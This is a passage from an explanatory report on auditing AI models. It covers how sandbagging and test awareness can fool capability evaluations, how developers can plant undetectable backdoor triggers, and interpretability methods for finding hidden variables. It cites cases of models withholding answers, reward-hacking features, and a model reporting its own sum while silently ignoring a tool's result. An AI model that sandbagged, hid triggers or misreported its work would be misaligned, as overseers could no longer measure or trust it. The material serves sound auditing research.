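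Behavioural testing can reveal clumsy sandbagging. A model that answers only 5 per cent of four-option questions correctly probably knows many of the answers, since guessing would get about 25 per cent. But a model that aims for 25 per cent would look the same as one that is guessing. Sandbagging could also distort measurements of evaluation awareness, because a model could deny that it recognises a test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers have checked whether models answer honestly when asked if they are being tested.

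Auditors can measure how well their tests bring out an ability by trying them on a model known to have it, which Kaur calls a positive control. Suppose a team of experts gets dangerous help from 90 per cent of capable models and wrongly reports success with 10 per cent of incapable ones. If the auditor starts by giving a new model a 50 per cent chance of being capable, a failed attempt by the team lowers that chance to 10 per cent.

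Now suppose that a capable model would sandbag successfully in 80 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. The team's success rate with such models falls from 90 to 18 per cent, and a failed attempt lowers the chance that the new model is capable only from 50 to 48 per cent. The auditor sees the same result with or without sandbagging, but with sandbagging it is almost no evidence that the model lacks the capability. The positive control would not reveal the difference unless the control model sandbagged too. A later section describes an experiment in which auditors, some with access to internals, tried to catch sandbagging models.

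### Dishonest developers and hidden triggers

The company under audit may also cheat. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, compare this with the diesel scandal, in which a carmaker's vehicles detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. They argue that research on auditing has mostly assumed that the company's answers are honest.

A company can cheat by choosing which records the auditor sees. A bank that wants to hide unequal approval rates could hand over 1,000 accurate records of real decisions, selected so that the groups' rates match. Le Merrer and Tredan cite a study by Fukuchi and co-authors showing that a company can make such a sample statistically indistinguishable from an honest one, even for an auditor who knows the distribution of the full data. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from complete records, and check their completeness against something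 the bank cannot easily edit, such as payments to borrowers.

A company can also change the model after the audit without changing its answers to the auditor's questions. How much it can hide this way depends on the kind of model. Suppose a bank approves everyone above some income, and the auditor finds that it rejects applicants who earn €30,000 and approves those who earn €30,100. As long as the bank uses a single cut-off, it cannot change any decision outside that range without contradicting one of its answers. If it used a large neural network instead, it could keep both answers and change nearly all its other decisions. Le Merrer and Tredan report that methods for preventing such manipulation do not work efficiently for models this flexible. Controls over changes to the model, or repeated tests that the bank cannot tell from ordinary applications, are more practical.

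Hidden triggers, like the striped glasses in the earlier face-recognition example, are even harder to detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a trigger can be impossible in practice to find by querying the model. Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

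In a loan model, the signature could be hidden in the last digits of many amounts on the application. If those digits form a valid signature for the rest of the application, the model approves the loan. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like a model without this check. To see any difference, the auditor would have to forge a signature. At a typical level of security, this would take 2^128 attempts, or about 10^22 years at a billion attempts a second. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a practical amount of time.

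Somebody who examined this model's computations might notice the signature check. But Goldwasser and her co-authors also showed that, for some simple kinds of model, even full access to the weights would not help. In these models, one layer's weights are chosen at random and left fixed, and training adjusts only what comes after it. A dishonest developer can instead choose those weights to create a trigger, and nobody without the key can tell them from truly random ones in a practical amount of time.

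The white-box result does not cover large language models trained in the usual way, and neither result shows that any model in use has such a trigger. The trigger would have almost no effect on a claim about average approval rates, because ordinary applicants would never set it off, but it would make false the claim that no applicant can force an approval. For the simple models, an auditor could get better evidence by supplying the random numbers for training and confirming that the developer used them than by inspecting the weights.

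### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues made five objections to audits that rely on black-box access. Cathy O'Neil, whose company does such audits, answered all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She mostly considers claims about outcomes, while several of the objections concern claims about how a model works.

**Black-box tests do not give a general understanding of the model.** Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they miss unusual failures. O'Neil replies that she does not guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get and sees how the system treated real people. Her reply is strong for claims about past outcomes, since an auditor who has every loan decision from last year can calculate that year's gap in approval rates with no sampling error. But a model awaiting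 release has no history, and last year's decisions may contain no example of a rare failure or a hidden trigger. The auditor also cannot determine from those decisions whether the model inferred ethnicity from postcodes.

**Auditors who test only behaviour cannot study the system's components separately.** For example, they cannot tell whether a language model refused a request or a filter blocked it. O'Neil agrees but says that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where. This is right if the claim being audited covers the whole system as customers use it, but not if the claim is that the model is safe without the filter. That second claim matters if somebody steals the weights, because they could then run the model without the filter.

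**The results can mislead.** A system with biased reasoning can pass tests for discrimination, especially if its developer knows the tests. O'Neil says that auditors don't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes, preferably on a whole battery of tests. She is right that the reasoning doesn't matter for claims about outcomes, but the system must also pass on cases that the developer could not predict. The objection still holds for a claim that the model does not use ethnicity, because the auditor then has to assess the reasoning itself.

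**Black-box explanations of decisions are often unreliable.** O'Neil goes further, calling explanations of algorithms almost always nonsense, and argues that auditors should test for harm instead. An auditor can measure approval rates without explaining a single decision, but Casper and colleagues note that some laws entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision. If a bank claims that its explanations give the true reasons for its rejections, the auditor has to check that claim, and measuring harm does not test it.

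**Black-box tests offer little help in fixing failures.** O'Neil replies that repairs are a job for engineers, and that an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. This is the best of her replies, and it applies to claims about mechanism as well as outcomes. But the auditor may still need to know the cause of a failure to judge how far it extends. An auditor who knows that the invoice model misclassified an invoice because of one supplier's layout can check that supplier's other invoices, while an auditor who doesn't know the cause has to test more widely.

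Cen and Alur point out that black-box testing lets an auditor attribute the results directly to the system, use the same test on different kinds of model, and keep that test unchanged when the developer changes its training methods. Le Merrer and Tredan add that white-box methods have to be tailored to each model, and that relying on a company's disclosures gives the company more ways to cheat.

But these advantages do not help an auditor show that a failure never happens. Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee this without further assumptions. The 3/n limit, for example, shrinks with every clean test but never reaches zero. They suggest that thoroughly understanding a model's computations could provide evidence against failures that no test has found. When they wrote in 2024, researchers had attempted this only for simple tasks.

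## What would show that a model contains and uses a particular internal variable?

An auditor with white-box access to a bank's loan model can record every activation, but none is labelled "ethnicity". The auditor can look for evidence of three claims. The weakest is that someone can infer the applicant's ethnicity from the activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information to calculate a score. The strongest is that a proposed account of the model covers everything that affects the score, from which the auditor could also learn what the model does not use.

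### Reading a variable from the activations

A probe is a small model trained to read a property from another model's activations. To build one, the auditor runs perhaps 10,000 past applications through the loan model, records the activations at one layer (a stage of the computation), and notes each applicant's ethnic group. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

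p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and so on are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The function σ converts any total into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 3 gives about 0.95. Training finds the weights that best predict the recorded groups, and the auditor then tests the probe on other applicants.

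A probe can read quantities that a network never calculates. In the small loan network described earlier, A = income − missed payments, B = 2 × missed payments − income, and the score is 3 × A − 2 × B. Whenever A and B are both positive, A + B equals the number of missed payments, and 3 × A + 2 × B equals income plus missed payments. For the rejected applicant, with an income of 4 and 3 missed payments, A is 1 and B is 2, so the two sums are 3 and 7. The network doesn't calculate the second sum, and a lender would have no use for it, but a probe can read it because the activations contain the numbers needed to work it out.

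A probe with thousands of activations to choose from can also learn a property on its own. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, whose random labels only the probe can learn. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains how to build one for a probe that identifies parts of speech. The researcher gives each distinct word a random part of speech and uses that label throughout the texts, so "walk" might be labelled an adjective everywhere. A probe that learns these labels easily can memorise words, and may have done the same with the real labels.

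Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For the loan model's control task, the auditor could give every postcode a random label. If a probe predicts the applicants' real ethnic group with 92 per cent accuracy and the random labels with 88 per cent, its selectivity is only 4 points, and most of its success may come from memorising postcodes. Hewitt and Liang found that, among probes that identified parts of speech with similar accuracy, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones, which is a reason to start with a simple probe.

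Low selectivity does not prove that a probe is bad. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored about 94 per cent on real parts of speech and 74 per cent on random labels. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions whether random labels are absent from the activations, since activations that identify a word also determine the label the researcher gave it.

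Researchers can also design a control to rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes on them. The original probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so their predictions depended on more than position. An auditor testing a probe for ethnicity could likewise shuffle the ethnicity labels among applicants with the same postcode and train a new probe. If the original probe still does better, it uses information about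 ethnicity beyond what the postcode provides.

### Testing whether the model uses it

Suppose the loan network has another activation, D, which is 1 for applicants from one ethnic group and 0 for everyone else, and the weight on D in the score is 0. A probe can read membership in that group from D perfectly, but D has no effect on any decision. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a network of this kind to show that probes cannot directly measure what a model uses.

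A probe can read information that the model does not use, even when that information has no activation of its own. If the auditor adds 2 to A and 3 to B, a probe that reads 2 × A + 3 × B will report a value 13 higher. The score, 3 × A − 2 × B, will not change, because 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 is zero.

To find out what the model uses, the auditor has to change activations and observe the output. There are three common ways to do this.

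**Ablation** removes a variable, for example by setting it to zero. As shown earlier, setting B to 0 for the rejected applicant raises the score from −1 to 3, so the network uses B. But ablation can put a network into a state that real inputs rarely produce. Setting both A and B to zero gives a score of 0 and an approval, but normally only an applicant with no income and no missed payments would produce those values.

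**Activation patching** replaces an activation with its value from another input. An applicant with an income of 3 and two missed payments has A = 1 and B = 1, which gives a score of 1, and the network approves the loan. The rejected applicant also has A = 1, but B = 2. If the auditor inserts B = 1 into the rejected applicant's run, the score rises to 1 and the network approves the loan, so B accounts for the whole difference between the two decisions.

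**Steering** adds a chosen amount to the activations. Adding 1 to A raises every applicant's score by 3. Steering shows that the output responds to a change, but not that the model makes such a change itself when it processes ordinary applications.

An intervention can also miss a variable that the model uses. Suppose two activations, D and E, both mark the applicant's ethnic group with the same value, and the network subtracts 5 times the larger of the two from the score. If the auditor sets only one of them to zero, the other keeps its value and the score does not change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such redundancy is common in neural networks and is a major reason causal methods give ambiguous results. The auditor would have to set both D and E to zero, but in a real model would not know in advance which activations duplicate each other.

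### Comparing the network with an algorithm

Intervening on a single activation shows that it affects the model's output but may not show what it represents. To learn that, the auditor needs a hypothesis about the steps of the calculation, which can be written as an algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables correspond to parts of the network in such a way that changing a variable and changing the matching part always lead to the same output.

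Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and stores the result at some location, then adds c. Given (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. Given (4, 5, 6), it should store S = 9. The auditor runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again but replaces the contents of that location with those from the (4, 5, 6) run. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12. Activation patching is called an interchange intervention when, as here, the auditor compares the result with an algorithm's prediction.

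An output of 12 is good evidence but not conclusive, because other hypotheses also predict it. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing the sum of any two numbers with the sum of their counterparts adds 6 to the output. The hypotheses predict different outputs in a second test, which inserts the contents from (5, 1, 9).

| What the location holds | Output with contents from (4, 5, 6) | Output with contents from (5, 1, 9) |
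|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| b + c | 12 | 11 |
| a + c | 12 | 16 |
| a alone | 9 | 10 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Alternative hypotheses about a model's internal variables are worth testing. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It compared five hypotheses about what each layer had added so far: none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers.

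If the three numbers are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ways to pair one input with another. If the network gives the predicted output for every pair, it behaves as though it stores S at that location. The auditor must also show that another location holds c. For larger problems, the auditor tests a sample of pairs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts. If 940 of 1,000 swaps give that output, the IIA is 94 per cent.

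A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can be misleading when there are few possible outputs. Suppose an algorithm for loan decisions predicts that 80 per cent of swaps will leave the decision unchanged. An auditor who intervenes on an activation that has no effect on the decision will then get an IIA of 80 per cent. It is better to report the IIA separately for the swaps that should change the decision.

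Even a perfect IIA for one variable supports only the claim that the network uses that variable in the way described, not that the account is complete. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers often find one real pathway but not all the others that contribute to a behaviour. Most methods for tracing a language model's computations also explain only one generated token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which makes it hard to explain behaviour that develops over a long answer.

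### Finding where S is stored

The test above assumed that the auditor knew where to look. A network can spread S over many activations, each of which also carries other information. Suppose the adding network has two activations:

h₁ = 0.6 × S + 0.8 × c

h₂ = −0.8 × S + 0.6 × c

and outputs 1.4 × h₁ − 0.2 × h₂, which equals S + c. For (1, 2, 3), h₁ is 4.2 and h₂ is −0.6. For (4, 5, 6), they are 10.2 and −3.6. If the auditor inserts the second value of h₁ into the first run, the output is 14.4. Inserting h₂ instead gives 6.6. Neither swap gives 12, so an auditor who tests one activation at a time would wrongly conclude that the network does not compute S.

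Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, looks for combinations of activations instead. It treats h₁ and h₂ as coordinates on a map and rotates the axes. In this example, the right rotation gives two new coordinates:

0.6 × h₁ − 0.8 × h₂ = S

0.8 × h₁ + 0.6 × h₂ = c

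The auditor changes only the first coordinate, S, from 3 to 9 and rotates back. Now h₁ is 7.8 and h₂ is −5.4, and the network outputs 12.

The search starts with an arbitrary rotation, picks two inputs, and uses the algorithm to calculate what the output should be after the swap. It then makes the swap in the rotated coordinates, lets the network finish its calculation, and measures the error. A standard training procedure adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats over many pairs. The network's weights never change. The researcher still has to choose which layer to search and how many coordinates to assign to S, although a later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the number of coordinates.

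Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. The search found a mapping to the expected algorithm with an IIA of 100 per cent. The best mapping based on individual activations reached 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A second experiment used a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The search found what looked like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A further search inside this variable split it almost perfectly into two parts, each of which stored one of the words. The network was therefore storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. An auditor who finds an apparent variable for ethnicity should make the same check, because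 it might be a first name and a postcode stored together.

### When the mapping does the work

Researchers can also use mappings much more complicated than a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible mapping is allowed, almost any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. Their theorem assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that would produce it.

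This is because the activations then identify the input. A complicated enough mapping can recover the input from them, calculate the answer that the algorithm requires, and produce activations that make the network give that answer. The mapping is then carrying out the algorithm itself, so the result reveals nothing about how the network computes the answer.

The researchers also showed this in practice, using small language models that had random weights and had learned nothing. In the task, Kristi gives something to a friend and the model has to name the friend. The researchers used a complicated mapping to match the untrained models to an algorithm for the task with an IIA of 100 per cent.

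One reply is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the mapping failed, which suggests that it had memorised names. An auditor's tests should therefore include kinds of cases that were not used to find the mapping, such as applicants from other regions.

Another reply is to allow only simple mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. If any mapping counts, the answer is trivial, so many philosophers concluded that the criteria had to be stricter. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the choice of mappings is best studied together with how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict.

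The experiments with language models give some support to simple mappings. As one of the models was trained, linear mappings became more accurate roughly in step with its ability to do the task, whereas the most complicated mapping was nearly perfect from the start. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings for this reason. There is also evidence that networks store some information in ways that linear mappings cannot capture. An auditor who allows only linear mappings is making an assumption about the model and should state it in the report.

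Even linear mappings can create false findings, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Suppose the auditor of the loan network describes its activations by the idle activation D and the difference A − D, instead of by D and A. This loses no information. For the rejected applicant, D is 0 and A − D is 1. The auditor inserts D = 1 from another applicant and keeps A − D at 1, which raises A to 2 and the score from −1 to 2. Ethnicity seems to have turned a rejection into an approval, but D affects nothing in the network. The score rose because, in the auditor's coordinates, changing D while holding A − D fixed also changes A.

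Researchers looked for a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. People who add 27 and 64 carry a one from the units to the tens. If the model does the same, replacing its carry with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Using a linear mapping slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers found two dimensions in which such swaps often worked. Yet when they removed both dimensions, the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right.

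The mapping had joined two unrelated directions. One separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other shifts the answer by ten. The researchers could also make the supposed carry variable shift the answer by other amounts, although a carry in addition should add exactly ten. Removing the two dimensions may have had little effect because other parts of the model compensated, so the test is strong evidence rather than proof. An auditor who accuses a bank of using ethnicity should likewise show that decisions change when the variable is removed, as well as when it is inserted.

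### Several accounts of the same behaviour

A network may match more than one algorithm even under strict rules. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three activations each. One program could calculate this output by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another could check for each input separately whether it is the only 1. The two programs have different internal variables but always give the same output.

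The network was small enough for the researchers to check every part of it. They found 85 parts that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), with at least one match for each algorithm. When they increased the width of the hidden layers from two to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations but still left more than one.

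These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a large language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also found 3,209 valid sub-networks in the last layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits.

How much this matters depends on the audited claim. If a bank claims that its model computes a debt ratio and then compares it with a threshold, two incompatible accounts with equal support would leave that claim unproven. But if every account that fits the evidence includes an effect of ethnicity on the score, the auditor does not need to choose between them. The auditor can also try to distinguish the accounts with new interventions for which they imply different results, as in the second test of the adding network.

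Researchers can explain the same model in different ways, which is a problem when an explanation becomes part of an audit file. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence about a model's internal variables does not survive reasonable changes in how researchers analyse the model. It cites a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour and a third found both partly correct. An auditor can guard against this by committing to a method before seeing the results, or by reporting the results of several reasonable methods.

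### Findings in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to human emotions, because they had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, and a simple probe trained on its activations predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative better than chance.

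The probe may have classified the reviews correctly, because even a random network passes on information about the words in its input, and words such as "awful" are strong clues to a review's sentiment. But the probe's success doesn't show that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. These are networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long list, which researchers then try to label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from language models with random weights could score close to those from trained models for interpretability. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but constrained parts of the autoencoder to random values. These versions scored 0.87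 for interpretability and 0.73 in a test of editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72.

These results show that a high score is weak evidence unless the auditor knows what score the same method would get when there is nothing to find. Trained models may still contain meaningful variables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing each finding with explicit alternatives, such as a network with random weights or data with shuffled labels. If there were no real difference between the model and 20 random versions of it, the chance that the model would beat them all is at most 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. But a random network is a weak comparison. To test the claim that a loan model has learned to infer ethnicity, shuffling the labels within each postcode would be more demanding.

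### Why absence is harder to show

Many audit claims are negative, for example that a model does not use ethnicity, does not detect tests, does not deliberately fail them, or has no hidden trigger. An auditor can show that a loan model uses ethnicity by finding one variable that passes the tests above. Showing that it does not use ethnicity is harder, because the auditor has to rule out such a variable in every layer, every way of storing the information, and every combination of activations that could substitute for one another, on every kind of loan application.

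A failed search may only mean that the auditor used the wrong method. Geiger, Wu and colleagues describe a small network that correctly reports whether two statements are both true. When they tested its activations one at a time, the network did not match the obvious algorithm, but after they rotated the coordinates by 20 degrees, it matched perfectly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used a more complicated mapping to look for a variable that stored the first of four objects. The IIA stayed around 50 per cent, no better than guessing, but further experiments suggested that the information was there and that their mapping was too weak to extract it.

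An auditor who uses a simple mapping may miss a variable that the model uses. More powerful mappings do not solve this problem, because with an unrestricted mapping the auditor can find almost any variable in almost any network, and so can no longer tell a model that uses ethnicity from one that does not.

The auditor can measure how strongly a failed search suggests that a variable is absent by planting the variable in copies of the model, as in the positive controls described earlier. Suppose the auditor trains 20 copies of the loan model to penalise one ethnic group by a known amount, and the search finds the variable in 18 of them but also wrongly reports it in 5 per cent of copies that do not use ethnicity. If the auditor initially gives the bank's model a 50 per cent chance of using ethnicity, a failed search lowers this to about 10 per cent. If the penalty is smaller and the search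 finds the variable in only 8 of the 20 copies, a failed search lowers the chance only to 39 per cent. These figures are probably optimistic, because planted variables may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

The auditor can test more directly whether anything outside a proposed account matters. Suppose the bank claims that the score depends only on A and B. The auditor keeps both at their original values and replaces all the other activations in that layer with those of an applicant from a different ethnic group. This changes D and E together, so neither can mask the other's effect. If 3,000 such swaps change no decision, the 3/n limit described earlier implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that swaps like these would change fewer than 0.1 per cent of decisions. The auditor then only has to check whether A and B carry information about ethnicity beyond what income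 and missed payments reveal.

This works only if the account is nearly complete, which is rare for large models. The result also applies only to the kinds of application the auditor tested. A hidden trigger that appears in none of the test applications would not change any of the 3,000 decisions, and in some simple models, as noted earlier, even full access to the weights may not reveal it. An auditor who finds no sign of ethnicity should therefore report which layers and mappings the search covered, the smallest planted effect it could detect, and which applications it used, rather than state that the model contains no such variable.

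## What have interpretability methods shown about current language models?

An auditor can test every candidate variable by hand in a network with two activations, but a large language model has thousands of activations at each layer, and the auditor often doesn't know which concepts to look for. Researchers have developed methods that search for concepts, trace their effects or describe them in words. Later checks have confirmed some of the findings, and Anthropic now uses several of these methods to assess its own models. None of the methods explains everything that affects a model's output.

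### Sparse autoencoders

A network can store more concepts than it has activations because each concept can have its own combination of activations. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these concepts by describing each set of activations using a few features, each of which is one such combination.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the autoencoder has learned three features: X is (1, 0), Y is (0, 1) and Z is (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (1.2, 1.6) then equal 1.2 × X + 1.6 × Y, but they also equal 2 × Z. Training minimises

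reconstruction error + λ × sum of feature strengths

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original activations and the rewritten ones, and λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up to use fewer features. Neither version has any error, but the strengths add up to 2.8 in the first and 2 in the second, so training favours Z. A researcher or another model then reads the texts that activate Z most strongly and gives Z a label, such as "refusal".

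The rewritten activations rarely match the originals exactly. If the original activations are (1.2, 1.7) and the autoencoder still writes them as 2 × Z, it leaves out 0.1. Suppose that this 0.1 marks applicants from one ethnic group, and a later layer multiplies it by −50. Their scores fall by 5 points, but an auditor who reads only the features will not see the 0.1 that lowered them.

One of the clearest results shows how a model withholds answers. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got them all right. When they added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, it got only 62 right (48.1 per cent), about as many as it would by guessing. Using a variant of the sparse autoencoder, they found that features for harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention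 to the correct answer. Steering against a single refusal feature raised its accuracy to 93 per cent.

An auditor who saw only the wrong answers could have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. The intervention showed that the model still had it, and a claim about sandbagging needs this kind of evidence. But the researchers already knew what caused the wrong answers, and could have restored the right ones by deleting the statement about harm. An auditor looking for sandbagging would not know the cause in advance. Goel and colleagues also ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

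Checking a model's features takes little enough computation to be practical for monitoring. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, the company identified features for deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers). An automated system then checked samples of the model's training transcripts for these features. Reviewers can start with the transcripts in which a feature was active and dismiss any false alarms after reading them.

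Sparse autoencoders have done worse than simpler tools when researchers compared the two. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on its attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the model's raw activations outperformed probes on the autoencoder's features, especially on kinds of request that were absent from the training examples. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

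Harmful intent is a known concept, so researchers can label examples of it and train a probe. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and might reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, but it can also miss unfamiliar concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on generic text and applied it to a model with a planted hidden aim. The autoencoder had features for some of the model's quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the aim that explained them.

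Another response is to question whether models need rewriting at all. Researchers turned to learned features because individual neurons, the units that produce many of a model's activations, seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argue that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. If they are right, an auditor could study neurons directly and avoid reconstruction error. Their study includes a comparison with random directions, which matters because features from random networks can also score well on interpretability.

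### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces one output back through the model's internal features to its input. Unlike a list of features, it shows how they combine to produce an answer. The small loan network described earlier is simple enough to trace exactly. It computes A = income − missed payments and B = 2 × missed payments − income, and its score is 3 × A − 2 × B. The rejected applicant has an income of 4 and 3 missed payments.

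| Path | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Income → A → score | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Income → B → score | −2 × −4 = 8 |
| Missed payments → A → score | 3 × −3 = −9 |
| Missed payments → B → score | −2 × 6 = −12 |
| Total | −1 |

SHAP would give the same values for this network and for one that produces the same scores without computing A. Their attribution graphs would differ, because in the second network the effects of 12 and −9 go directly from the inputs to the score.

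The graph explains only one decision. If the same applicant had missed only 1 payment, B would be zero and both paths through it would disappear. An auditor who had drawn only the graph for that second case would not know that B matters.

To graph a language model's calculation, researchers first replace part of it with sparse features, so that they can label the points. They then estimate how much each feature affects later ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. The model was therefore planning the rhyme ahead, which nobody could have established from the finished poem.

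The same researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. At that rate, an auditor with 20 suspicious transcripts could expect to explain about five. The number could be lower because the researchers chose their own prompts and knew the method better than an auditor would.

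Attribution graphs have been more useful for checking a specific hypothesis. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored its tools' results. In one test, researchers asked it to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a graph in which a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question. When the model wrote its answer, this feature outweighed the one for the tool's result. The model had worked out the sum beforehand and relied on its own answer.

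The graph gives an auditor good evidence about what caused this particular error. Establishing how often the model ignores its tools would take many more behavioural tests. The graph also does not show whether the same mechanism is responsible when the model misreports a web search or a bank balance.

### Descriptions of activations in words

Reading features and graphs takes time and expertise. Some newer methods instead use a language model to describe activations directly. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, trained to accept activations in place of words and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained each oracle on about a million examples, which took 10 hours on an advanced AI chip for a model with 8 billion parameters. The oracle also works on versions of the model that have been trained further, so an auditor would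 not need a new one for each version.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives an example of how to question an oracle carefully. The researchers built a model to study how models recognize tests without saying so. They gave an oracle activations from three depths of the model and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They then repeated the question with the options reversed, because an oracle's answers may be biased toward whichever option comes last.

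An activation oracle's answer can be correct and still mislead an auditor. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. For example, if a loan application mentions that the applicant sends money to relatives in Lagos, an oracle might reconstruct the phrase and answer that the applicant is Nigerian, even though the loan model never made that inference. The auditor would then wrongly attribute the oracle's inference to the loan model.

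*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. It also found that the confidence an oracle states can be almost useless for predicting whether it is correct. An auditor can instead ask for several answers and keep only those that mostly agree. This reduces invented answers, but an oracle can make the same mistake repeatedly.

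An oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes information present in the activations from information an oracle can put into words. It studies oracles whose further training gave them blind spots for particular concepts. If a developer supplies the oracle for an audit, the auditor should therefore test it on activations known to contain the concept.

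A natural language autoencoder does not need questions, or training examples with known answers about activations. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives a set of activations and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards a close match, which researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

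1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean)

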